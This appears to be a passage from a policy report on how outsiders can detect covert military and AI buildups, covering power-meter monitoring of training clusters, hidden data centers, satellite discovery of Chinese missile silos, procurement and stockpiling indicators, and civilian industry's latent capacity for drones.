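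Parshall used more realistic data on a smaller scale, adding power logs from real training jobs to recordings from two campus grids. The jobs' power rhythm was often clear at the building's meter but faint or absent farther upstream on the grid. The jobs ran on 8 or 16 chips, and their rhythm repeated every 10 to 16 seconds, slower than any Kimpson and colleagues searched for. A monitor meant for small sites would have to cover those slower rhythms too.

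### Who can read the meters

Both studies assume that the searcher has trustworthy measurements. Parshall considers a government that searches its own country and trusts its utilities' data, and Kimpson and colleagues give the inspector a tamper-evident meter on the site. These assumptions are reasonable for a government looking for a company's hidden chips, or for inspectors admitted under a treaty. They do not hold for a state trying to learn what a rival state is hiding, because the rival controls its own utilities and could withhold or falsify the records.

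Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such a state and expect power data to be of little help. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret data center. They would rather track the chips from the factory. Parshall finds that much smaller sites can be detected. The two results are compatible because a utility could find a 6-megawatt site in its own records, but an outsider without meter readings could not.

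A site with its own generator may not appear in the utility's records. Parshall leaves off-grid power for future work. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over many sites, and they note that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. American power plants, however, must report their output every month, and those that burn fuel also appear in emissions reports. Gas turbines can also be counted from the air, as xAI's were in Memphis. A secretive state would not publish such reports, so outsiders would have only physical traces to look for, and a nuclear reactor gives off no exhaust.

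### Under the sea and underground

Existing data centers on the seabed, which have attracted attention as a possible hiding place, are tiny. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and drew 240 kilowatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that training a model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents would require 150 to 200 megawatts and about 75 to 100 steel pods.

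Heat would rarely reveal a working underwater cluster. In a lake or sheltered inlet, it could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees Celsius, enough for a satellite to detect, but in most open coastal water, currents would dilute the heat until it was indistinguishable from natural variation. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometers away. Most of that range lies within a country's territorial sea, which extends 22 kilometers from the coast, and ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. Confirming that the source was a data center would probably require an underwater vehicle with sonar.

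Building and repairing the cluster would be far more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Large training runs are also interrupted often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. An owner who couldn't send in a technician would need many spare parts already in place, or regular visits by ships that satellites can see.

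The study therefore rates underwater sites as a much harder way to evade a treaty than underground ones, where technicians can walk in and construction can pass for mining. It rates ordinary industrial buildings as easier still. Land-based sites may be easier to find once they are running, but the study concludes that the difficulty of hiding construction at sea would probably outweigh this. This ranking is a judgment rather than a measured comparison, because the study calculates heat and sound only for underwater sites. An underground cluster of the same size would also have to shed at least 150 megawatts of heat, and the study does not estimate how visible that would be.

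## How soon do satellites reveal new factories, shipyards and missile silos?

New factories, shipyards and missile silos are easiest to see while they are being built, because the work takes months or years and much of it happens in the open. How soon outsiders discover them depends mainly on whether satellite companies will sell the pictures and whether anyone examines them.

Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Most of these satellites take images whose pixels each cover three or four meters of ground, which is enough to show a new road or a large shed. Satellites sharp enough to show cooling fans cover far less ground in a day, so someone usually has to tell the operator where to point them. Analysts therefore tend to search the coarse images and order sharp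 ones of anything unusual.

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Heat images can suggest that a factory or data center is running, but they show little about what a factory makes.

Archived satellite images matter as much as new ones because they let analysts measure how long a site went unnoticed. Planet keeps its daily images, so an analyst who finds a site today can look back to the last day the ground was empty.

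### Three silo fields in one summer

In June 2021 the analyst Decker Eveleth found about 120 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles under construction in the desert near Yumen, in northwestern China. The discovery built on an earlier project to map the units of China's rocket force (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021, *Chinese ICBM Silos*). It took Lewis and Eveleth weeks of studying commercial satellite images (Anchorage Daily News, 2021). The Washington Post reported the Yumen field on June 30. The Federation of American Scientists announced a second field, near Hami in Xinjiang, on July 26, and a US Air Force research institute described a third, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, on August 12 (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*).

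Sources disagree about when work at Yumen began. Shephard Media's *What’s the reason behind China’s ICBM silo building spree?* puts the start of "major construction" in early 2021, while Kristensen and Korda (2021) say March 2020. Satellite images support the earlier date. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* reports that the first 11 shelters at Yumen went up between March and October 2020, and builders normally put up a shelter before the main digging starts. The later date probably refers to a surge in the work, since the encyclopedia article *Decker Eveleth*, about the analyst, places most of the construction after February 2021.

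The other two start dates are uncertain by a few weeks. In their first report on Hami for the federation, quoted by Yeni Şafak, Kristensen and Korda said that construction began at the start of March 2021, but in September they gave the date as February. Lee used free Sentinel-2 images in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* to conclude that work at Ordos had begun by mid-May. Kristensen and Korda say it began in April or May.

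| Silo field | Start of work | First publication | Public detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 | 15 to 16 months |
| Hami | Start of March 2021, or February | July 26, 2021 | Almost 5 months, or up to 6 |
| Ordos | Mid-May 2021, or April | August 12, 2021 | About 3 months, or up to 4½ |

The lags got shorter partly because researchers had learned what to look for, and partly because all three publications came within six weeks of each other, so the youngest field would have the shortest lag anyway. The six weeks are more informative than the lags, since that is how long researchers needed to find two more fields once they knew the pattern.

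Yumen's long lag also looks worse than it was, because for most of 2020 the site consisted of a few sheds scattered over an area that eventually reached 1,110 square kilometers. Counted from the surge in February 2021, the lag is four to five months, about the same as at Hami. Planet Labs maintains that nobody could have made the first two discoveries without its constant monitoring. The company has an interest in saying so but is probably right, because few customers would have ordered high-resolution images of an empty desert.

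These lags apply only to the public. Good Authority, a political science site, argues that US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, probably knew about the fields long before the public did. US officials had been saying for several years that China would at least double its stock of warheads, without giving the public details to support this.

### What the covers hid

At each silo, workers cleared the ground, put up a shelter, dug and built underneath it, and took the shelter down several months later. They put up 11 solid sheds at Yumen, then switched to inflatable domes, each covering 4,125 square meters, somewhat less than an American football field. The domes had a practical use because winter temperatures in parts of the region fall below −25 degrees Celsius, and concrete poured in such cold can freeze and crack.

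The domes also hid the stage of the work when analysts could have learned most about the design, while the hole was open and crews were fitting the silo's components. Radar helped only a little. In July 2021 the satellite company Capella Space took a radar image of a dome at Yumen. Analysts could make out the frame of the vehicle airlock and signs of activity in the center, where they expected the hole to be.

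But the domes made the fields easier to find and identify, and they were easy to count. Identical domes stood at Jilantai, a training base of China's rocket force where earlier images had shown silos, and this linked the new sites to the missile program. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the silos at Yumen and Hami as about three kilometers apart in an almost perfect triangular grid. The builders at Ordos used round domes in a less regular layout, but Lee still recognized the site from its spacing and the pattern of digging. China could put up or take down a dome in a couple of days, but each one stood for months while satellites passed over daily.

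At first there was some doubt about what the silos were. Arise News reported that Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, had relayed a suggestion that they were foundations for wind turbines. The suggestion had some basis, because the Federation of American Scientists found wind farms elsewhere in China that resembled the silo fields in coarse images, though the turbines were much closer together. By late 2021 workers had removed more than 40 of the covers. Images of Yumen then showed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, and access roads with wide turns suited to missile trucks.

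Five years after the discovery, the public has a good count of the silos (120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 near Ordos) but knows very little about how many contain missiles. The Pentagon wrote in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields, though they accept that it may have happened unobserved. Lowering a missile into a silo takes far less time than building the silo, so a satellite can easily miss it. In April and May 2024, covers reappeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for loading missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think crews were repairing faulty lids. China may also plan to leave many silos empty and move missiles among them, so that an enemy would have to target them all.

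Finding the silos therefore gave a long warning of a possible threat but a poor measure of its size. If the Pentagon is right, about four years passed between the first discovery and the report that a third of the silos were loaded.

### Adding up the buildings

A buildup spread over many existing sites isn't discovered all at once. In November 2025 CNN's *‘A new arms race’* examined 136 sites connected to missile production or to China's rocket force and found expansion at 65 of 99 production sites and 22 of 37 bases, or 64 percent of the total. The sites had added more than 2 million square meters of floor space since early 2020.

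CNN listed the subsidiaries of China's two big state-owned missile contractors, looked for government notices about their building projects, and then searched satellite images for the places described. One notice mentioned a project in Shaanxi province belonging to a maker of solid-fuel rockets. Other notices gave its size and rough location, which was enough to find the exact spot. Blast walls were already going up there. More than a dozen of the sites had never appeared in public reports.

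The individual buildings were large enough to see in free satellite images. Two million square meters divided among 87 growing sites is about 23,000 each, the area of three soccer fields. On a single story, that would fill some 230 pixels of a Sentinel-2 image. Anyone who knew a site's location could have watched the construction, but working out the total growth required finding all the sites and measuring their buildings year by year. CNN calculated that the pace of expansion at the production sites nearly doubled in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its readers learned of that change more than three and a half years after it began, compared with a few months for a field of silos.

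The public had other evidence of the buildup by then. In December 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the rocket force's supply of missiles had grown by 50 percent in four years.

CNN's total is also less certain than a count of silos would be, because some of the sites have no visible link to missiles. CNN included them because of their owners, partners or secretive locations, and concluded that their purpose was at least partly military. The contractors also build space rockets and satellites, so some of the new floor space may have nothing to do with weapons. The 64 percent figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary Chinese factories grew over the same years, and it would be much less striking if half of them did.

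### From floor space to weapons

Even a perfect measurement of floor space would not show how many missiles a plant makes. A company can use a new hall as a warehouse, run it for one shift a day, or move an old production line into it to keep explosives farther from people. Output also depends on the scarcest component. A plant that doubles its assembly hall but can still get only 100 rocket motors a year can still make only 100 missiles a year. Experts told CNN that the extra space could lead to "potentially exponential" growth in capacity, but analysts can't confirm that from the buildings alone.

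Analysts who watch for new construction can also underestimate a buildup, because a factory that adds a night shift or better machines makes more in the same building. An AI lead could raise output this way by improving schedules, reducing defects or running robots in halls that satellites photographed years ago.

Counting a factory's products, if they spend time outdoors, is a better way to estimate output than measuring how much the site has grown. Militarnyi's *China Increases Production of Launchers for DF-26 Ballistic Missiles* describes how the defense publisher Janes did this at the Beijing Xinghang plant, which makes the trucks that carry and launch the DF-26, a missile able to reach Guam. Janes saw 59 launchers there in satellite images and put the plant's output in 2023 and 2024 at 72 or more. CNN found that a Beijing site involved in producing the same missile had grown by nearly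 50 percent since 2020, but nobody could have worked out the number of launchers from that figure.

Launcher counts can be hard to interpret. At 36 a year, 59 launchers would take about 20 months to build. Either the plant had sped up, as the report concludes, or finished launchers were waiting for the army to collect them. The number of launchers also doesn't show how many missiles there are, since a crew can reload.

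Warships are the easiest to spot under construction, because a yard assembles a large hull from sections that lie in the open for months, and the ship has to leave by water. In May 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published satellite images of hull sections for an aircraft carrier at the Jiangnan shipyard in Shanghai. The Pentagon dated the start of construction to 2018, so the images became public at most about 16 months after work began. China launched the ship, the Fujian, in June 2022 and commissioned it in November 2025. Rivals therefore had six and a half years of public warning before the ship entered service, and they knew how many carriers the yard was building.

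### Who can buy the pictures

Public discoveries like these depend on companies whose biggest customers are governments, and in 2026 the US government asked them to hold images back. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran at the end of February, and American officials feared that Iran would use commercial pictures to aim at US forces. Planet restricted access in steps:

- On March 6 it began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days.
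- On March 11 it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.
- On April 4 it made the hold indefinite and backdated it to about March 9. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Washington had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same.

The trade publication SatNews reported that Planet had lifted the restrictions by early July. Planet reopened about 250,000 images, according to Кенер (2026) in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*.

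Some limits remained. *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a notice from the image reseller Apollo Mapping, told customers in October that the zones where the company could not deliver sharp images, which had included some places in Europe and North America, had "shrunk significantly". In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarized a New York Times report that Planet and its competitor Vantor were restricting images of wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The summary does not date these restrictions, so Planet may have reimposed some of them, or the report may partly describe restrictions from the spring.

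The US government could presumably see everything throughout. Planet's satellites kept taking pictures, but software hid them from ordinary customers. Planet released some case by case, and journalists bought other images from Airbus in France or used free European ones. Iran had its own satellite images and, according to several news outlets, received more from China. Kevin O'Connell of the US Office of Space Commerce pointed out that China can easily photograph the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

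The Washington Post investigated damage to American bases despite the restrictions. Its reporters checked pictures released by Iran against older Planet images and coarser European ones. They found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, many more than the public had known about. One of the reporters told the Columbia Journalism Review that they could have been more precise with recent Planet images.

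A four-month hold on images does little harm when the subject is a shipyard or a silo field. An analyst who opened the archive in July could still date a foundation to March, and the project would have years to go. An indefinite hold would be more serious, and the US government can legally impose one. Since 1992 American satellite operators have needed a federal license that allows the government to order them to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001 it instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp pictures of Afghanistan. Rules from 2020 require any restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, but these limits presumably don't apply when a company complies voluntarily, as Planet did.

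The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry more broadly. Tighter control could stop American researchers and journalists from watching an American weapons plant, unless they bought images abroad, but it would do little to stop China, which has its own satellites.

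## Do purchases of materials, machine tools and components reveal military mobilization?

A weapons plant's purchases are better evidence of how much it makes than satellite images, which can show that it has a new hall. Shells need explosive and propellant, and missiles need precisely machined parts and electronics. The factory has to order these before it can deliver weapons, so a surge in production should appear in orders first. Some of the ordered goods cross borders, where customs offices record them.

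An outsider has to make assumptions to estimate weapons production from materials. The reverse calculation, from weapons to materials, is simple multiplication. A 155 mm artillery shell contains about 10 kilograms of TNT, according to *TNT and nitrocellulose shortage* (Tomé, 2025), so the European Union's target of two million shells a year, reported by Defence Matters, would take about 20,000 tons of TNT annually.

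### From cotton to shells

Russia is a good test because its gunpowder contains nitrocellulose made partly from cotton, which Russia hardly grows. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Assessment of Gunpowder and Explosives Manufacturing in Russia* starts from UN trade data and estimates that a ton of cotton pulp yields about 1.5 tons of nitrocellulose. It assumes that a tenth of this nitrocellulose goes into gunpowder and the rest into paints, inks and other products. Powder makers then mix each part of cotton nitrocellulose with up to four parts made from wood, which Russia has plenty of.

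| Tons | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton pulp imported | 2,460 | 7,722 |
| Nitrocellulose Russia could make from it | 3,691 | 11,582 |
| Nitrocellulose imported | 1,809 | 3,009 |
| Total nitrocellulose | 5,500 | 14,591 |
| Share assumed to go into gunpowder (10 percent) | 550 | 1,459 |
| Gunpowder, at most | 2,750 | 7,295 |

Average output in 2022–2024 works out to about twice the earlier level. Eurasia Daily Monitor infers that shell production may also have doubled, from 1.1 million new shells a year to 2.2 million. Those figures imply an average across all calibers of about 2.6 kilograms of powder and only a third of a kilogram of cotton pulp per shell.

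The weakest number is the 10 percent of nitrocellulose estimated to go into powder, which is adapted from German and American figures of 7.5 to 8.5 percent. If the Russian government moved another tenth of the nitrocellulose from paint to powder, powder output would double without any change in imports, and a government mobilizing for war might well do that first. Russian companies also keep at least a year's stock of these materials. The powder plants therefore may not have slowed down when nitrocellulose imports fell by two thirds in 2024.

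Hiring gives a partly independent check. Staff at ten Russian powder and explosives plants grew by 17 percent between 2021 and 2025, including 57 percent at Kazan and 39 percent at Tambov. Eurasia Daily Monitor calculates that the new workers and longer shifts could have raised output by up to 70 percent, which would mean at most 1.9 million shells. Production of toluene, the raw material for TNT, is harder to interpret. Russia made 42 percent more of it in 2024 than in 2021, but only 5 percent more than in 2015, so the size of the increase depends on the base year.

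Sources disagree about how much Russia's nitrocellulose imports have grown. UN data show a 25 percent rise in 2022. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Central Asia and Turkey Serving as Way-Points for Russia's Explosives Imports* (2024), the Wall Street Journal counted a 70 percent rise and found that imports by mid-2023 had already reached the UN figure for the whole year.

All these analysts were measuring a mobilization they already knew about. The cotton records would have given no warning of the invasion in February 2022. Russia's total supply of nitrocellulose in 2021 was about the same as in 2020 and lower than in each of the three years before that, and the surge came after the war had started.

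Intermediaries make the buyers harder to trace. The Moscow Times (2024) found that two Turkish companies and one Chinese company made 78 nitrocellulose deals with Russian buyers in 2023. Turkey buys most of its nitrocellulose from the European Union. The detour showed in the price, which rose from $2.90 a kilogram in 2021 to more than $4. ZN.UA's *Swiss Quality in Russian Propellant* describes a more elaborate arrangement for cellulose acetate, another material that the Perm powder plant buys. Importers tied to the tobacco industry, its main civilian user, bring it into Russia, and a firm that presents itself as a supplier of electrical equipment buys it for the plant. That firm does not appear in customs data as an importer. Journalists can sometimes trace such purchases with leaked or internal papers. OCCRP's *Central Asian Cotton Powers Russia's Sanctioned Gunpowder Plants* (2023) used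 them to trace Kazakh and Uzbek cotton pulp to the Kazan plant.

### Machine tools that changed route

Machine tools should give an earlier warning than powder, since a plant has to install them before it can expand. According to C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024), one of the Russian arms industry's greatest vulnerabilities is its dependence on foreign computer-controlled machine tools, which make parts for guided munitions and aircraft. United24 Media's *Russia Talks Self-Reliance, But 98% of Its Machine Tools Bought in 2024* reports that 98 percent of the machine tools Russia bought in 2024 were foreign.

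China supplied no more than 20 to 25 percent of Russia's imported industrial machinery in 2020 and 2021. By 2023 and 2024 it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of machine-tool imports, according to the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. Much of this increase was rerouted trade. The Insider reports that shipments of machines from the Japanese maker Tsugami to Russia through China grew roughly 150-fold between 2021 and 2024. Over the same years, imports credited to Japan, South Korea and Germany dwindled. Because China's exports include machines that Russia used to buy elsewhere, an analyst measuring new capacity has to add up imports from all sellers.

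Identifying the end user is even harder. An analyst quoted by the Kyiv Post examined 210 Russian importers of machine tools and found that at least 190 had worked with defense enterprises. But an importer with one arms maker among its customers may sell most of its machines to tractor factories. It would also help to know what share of importers worked with defense enterprises before the war.

China exported $1.9 billion of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Russia in the first half of 2025, according to Chinese customs data cited in SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*. Its total exports to Russia in that period were about $50 billion, judging by later figures in BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly* (2026). Doubling the dual-use trade would have raised that total by only 4 percent, which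 would be hard to notice when the total grew by more than 20 percent the following year. Such an increase would be clear only in the detailed records, which China could stop publishing.

### China's full oil tanks

Fuel stocks are an older warning sign. Collins (2024) told a US congressional commission, in *Energy Stockpiling as A China Strategic Warning Indicator*, that Germany nearly doubled its coal production between 1933 and 1939. But 1933 was near the bottom of the Depression, so some of the increase was recovery. Collins found only three other expansions of energy production in the past century with comparable global impact: Saudi oil before 1973, American shale, and Chinese coal after the pandemic. The Saudi and American expansions were not preparations for war, but people disagree about whether China's stockpiling is.

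China has not disclosed the size of its oil stocks since 2017, so outsiders estimate them in two ways. One uses radar satellites to measure the height of the lids that float on the oil in large crude tanks. The other subtracts the amount refineries process from the total of imports and domestic production. Russell (2026), in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, used the second method for August. Imports were 8.93 million barrels a day and domestic production was 4.34 million, but refineries processed 13.91 million, so about 640,000 barrels a day must have come out of storage. This method is fast, since the data were available by mid-September, but it is imprecise. An error of 1 percent in the refinery figure would change the answer by about 140,000 barrels a day.

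Estimates of how much oil China stockpiled in 2025 differ widely. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) estimates that China added 1.1 million barrels a day and ended the year with nearly 1.4 billion barrels. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that China added 430,000 barrels a day, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Where China Gets Its Oil*. Over a year, the difference is about 245 million barrels.

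Collins proposed treating aboveground tanks more than 65 percent full as a "yellow flag" that calls for closer scrutiny. China had room for about 1.8 billion barrels in 2024, so by the US government's estimate its storage would be 78 percent full, or 71 percent if China has since built the 169 million barrels of storage its oil companies planned. Both figures are above Collins's threshold, if the estimate is right. The estimated stock is also close to the 1.44 billion barrels that Collins used to model a blockade. In that model the oil lasts about five months at normal consumption, and two to four years if China cuts consumption by 45 percent.

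A war did follow, but the United States and Israel started it by attacking Iran. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports* reports that, with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz disrupted, China cut its crude imports by 30 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and took 363,000 barrels a day out of storage. The stockpile would be just as useful in a blockade over Taiwan, so its use in this war doesn't settle why China built it.

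China had plenty of other reasons to stockpile oil. Axios' *China stockpiled huge amounts of oil before Iran war* (2026) lists low prices, sanctions on China's suppliers and a new law requiring companies to hold more reserves. The Economist's *China stockpiles oil, metals and food* dates the start of the campaign, which also covers food and metals, to early 2024, when Donald Trump's return to the White House began to look possible. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that China would fill its oil tanks if it were preparing for war, and an 80 percent chance if it were worried only about prices and sanctions. Seeing full tanks would then multiply the odds of war preparation by only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80).

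Minerals have the same problem. Wischer (2024) cites a 1984 US intelligence estimate that considered Warsaw Pact stockpiling "in unusual quantities" a potentially telling sign of war preparation, but analysts still have to decide what is unusual. Collins suggests comparing oil stocks with their average over the past three and five years, but a buyer who adds a little each year also raises the average, so the buildup may not stand out.

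CSIS's *Economic Indicators of Chinese Military Action against Taiwan* treats slow stockpiling as an ambiguous sign and expects abrupt measures, such as a surge in medical stocks or a halt to exports of refined fuel, to be more informative. But abrupt measures can have civilian causes. In the second quarter of 2026, China's exports of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel fell by about 60 percent because Beijing restricted them to protect supplies at home. Observers can also miss real preparations, as most did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when they took its financial reserves and drive for self-sufficiency to be defensive.

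Where China stores fuel is probably better evidence of mobilization than how much it stores. Collins expects that China would move diesel and jet fuel to its southeast if it were preparing to invade Taiwan, and recommends watching depots within 500 miles of the island. A company merely buying cheap crude would have no reason to move fuel there. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024) recommends a classified assessment of whether US intelligence can still monitor these signs as China becomes less transparent.

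### Fifty leads from four million records

A small secret program won't change national totals, so analysts look for suspicious companies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, spent two years with C4ADS testing machine learning on public trade and other records. Its paper *Signals in the Noise* reports that the software drew 50 new leads from more than four million records, and that automated data preparation helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. The US government later added at least ten entities the project had identified to an export control list.

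Fifty leads are few enough for people to check by hand. If all ten listed entities came from those fifty, one lead in five was good enough for officials to act on, which is impressive given the low base rate. But some may have come from other parts of the project, and we can't tell from either number how many smugglers the software missed. Each lead is also about a company, which may be buying sensitive goods for a harmless customer.

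### The aluminum tubes

In its best-known mistake about procurement, US intelligence had samples of the goods and still misjudged their purpose. In March 2001 it learned that Iraq was seeking tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and it got some from a shipment seized abroad. Iraq wanted 60,000 of them, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*. The CIA believed they were for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy thought they were more likely for 81 mm rockets. In October 2002 most agencies sided with the CIA and treated the tubes as "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear program. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

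The presidential WMD Commission concluded that the agencies should have known this. The tubes had the same alloy and dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's experts, who called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

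Analysts had shown that the tubes Iraq ordered *could* go into centrifuges. They also needed to ask how much more likely the purchase was if Iraq had a centrifuge program than if it did not. A country that makes 81 mm rockets will want 81 mm tubes with or without a centrifuge program, so the order should barely have changed their estimate of whether Iraq had one. Instead, the CIA described the rocket explanation as a probable cover story, which left Iraq with almost no way to disprove that it was building centrifuges.

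Some evidence did support the CIA's view. Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than its rockets seemed to need, which investigators later attributed partly to pressure on engineers to make the rockets more accurate. Iraq was also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, which persuaded even the Department of Energy that the nuclear program had resumed. But these goods had other uses, and several ambiguous purchases are not proof if analysts interpret all of them with the same suspicion.

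The agencies that held this suspicion had badly underestimated Iraq's actual nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq also already owned 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts, imported before 1990, whose diameter would have suited centrifuges better. A record of Iraq's purchases in 2001 would not have shown this stock.

### What robots and drones would need

A rapid AI-led build-up of robots and drones would need motors, magnets, batteries and machine tools, of which batteries would probably be the easiest to obtain. If a small drone carries a 0.1 kilowatt-hour battery and an electric car a 60 kilowatt-hour one, a million drones would need as much battery capacity as about 1,700 cars. A million humanoid robots with 2 kilowatt-hours each would need the capacity of about 33,000 cars. Both figures are small compared with the more than 24 million electric cars that Chinese buyers alone had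 bought by 2024.

At 30 joint motors per robot, a million robots need 30 million motors, most of them with magnets and many with precision gears. Car factories use plenty of motors and magnets, but far fewer of these compact joints. The joints would probably run short first, followed by the machine tools that cut and grind their gears. Machine-tool orders would come earliest, because a gear factory can't open without the tools, whereas manufacturers can buy magnets month by month.

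Current trade data might reveal mobilization within weeks in a country that imports its machine tools, if somebody was looking at the right category. Motors would be harder to follow. Thousands of companies make them, while AI chips come from a handful of known factories, and customs codes sort motors largely by power, so a drone's motor may share a code with a fan's. China makes most of these components itself, so the parts for a build-up there might never cross a border. Outsiders would have to look for a drop in Chinese exports and rising prices abroad, either of which could have an ordinary commercial cause.

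An AI lead could also remove some of the signals that analysts now rely on. Russian institutes have tried for years to replace the cotton in gunpowder with flax, hemp or wood. If AI found a substitute, cotton imports would no longer be evidence of shell production. And a state with a large car industry might order few new machine tools to build robots, because it could convert its existing car plants.

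## Can civilian industry conceal military production capacity?

Latent capacity is civilian industrial capacity that could be switched to military production, such as a car plant that could build military robots. Anyone can see the plant, and its owner may publish how much it makes, but outsiders can't see whether the government intends to use it for war. The government may not have decided yet, in which case even spying on the cabinet wouldn't reveal a plan.

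How dangerous this is depends on how long a switch takes, which varies with the product.

| Product | What the switch requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Military as it stands | A new owner | Trucks, car ferries, small camera drones |
| Needs modest changes | A warhead or weapon mount, different software, a better radio | Attack drones, armed robot dogs |
| Needs a different production line | New tooling and trained staff | Tanks, aircraft engines, missiles |

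### Detroit in 1942

*The Auto Industry Goes to War* reports that the US government froze all car sales on January 1, 1942, and that the industry made no cars from February 1942 to October 1945. Carmakers had sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941. In 1943 they sold 139, according to San Jose State University, and over the war they built 2.6 million military trucks, more than 600,000 jeeps and about 49,000 tanks.

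A car plant could switch quickly if the weapon resembled a car. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports that converted plants made most of the trucks and jeeps, that tanks, aircraft and warships came from both existing plants and new government-funded ones, and that munitions required entirely new factories. Cadillac's Detroit plant is a well-known example of a fast switch. By the usual account, it built its last car in early February 1942 and its first M5 light tank less than two months later. The switch was easier because the M5 ran on two Cadillac car engines.

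Aircraft engines were much harder. The connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine took 93 manufacturing operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's (Geschelin 1942, *Conversion for War*). To make bombers, Ford built a new plant at Willow Run. Construction began in spring 1941, the first complete bombers came out in fall 1942, and the plant didn't reach its goal of about one an hour until 1944.

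Most of the weapons also came long after the first tank. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, dates the peak of American munitions output to late 1943 and early 1944. A foreign observer who took the sales freeze as the signal would have had about three months' warning of Cadillac's first tank and about two years' warning of the peak. Some of the delay was political. Washington set up its first mobilization agency in August 1939 and its last supervisory one in May 1943. A government that had settled in peacetime how to organize mobilization could probably move faster.

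### Ukraine's drones

A small attack drone is mostly hobby parts plus an explosive charge, so a country can begin making them with little special tooling. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. By July 2026 President Zelensky put output at 10 million a year, about twelve times the 2023 figure, and announced a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

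Much of the growth came from new firms. Ukraine went from seven drone makers to about 500 by 2025, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, counted 41 new aircraft companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, with drones accounting for nearly all of the growth. Ukraine shows how fast a country can scale up drone production from very little. China already had more than 19,000 drone manufacturers in September 2024, according to the US Army's TRADOC G-2 (2025), and would presumably need much less time to scale up.

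Ukrainian figures need some care because they come from a government that wants to impress both its enemy and its donors. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) draws on a press release about deliveries to a single procurement agency. The agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270 percent rather than 370, and it was in deliveries, not necessarily in production.

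A large industrial base doesn't guarantee a fast military build-up. Under a Pentagon drone program, the United States ordered 22,320 systems and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026, according to RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*.

### Could China make a billion drones a year?

*Factories First* (Feldmann and Keselman, 2025) makes the largest claim about latent capacity. It argues that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to make a billion armed drones annually, using less than 1 percent of the country's assembly capacity and less than 5 percent of its battery output. It doesn't explain the basis for the "under a year" estimate. For the United States, it projects a million drones a year after 12 months and 100 million by the fifth year.

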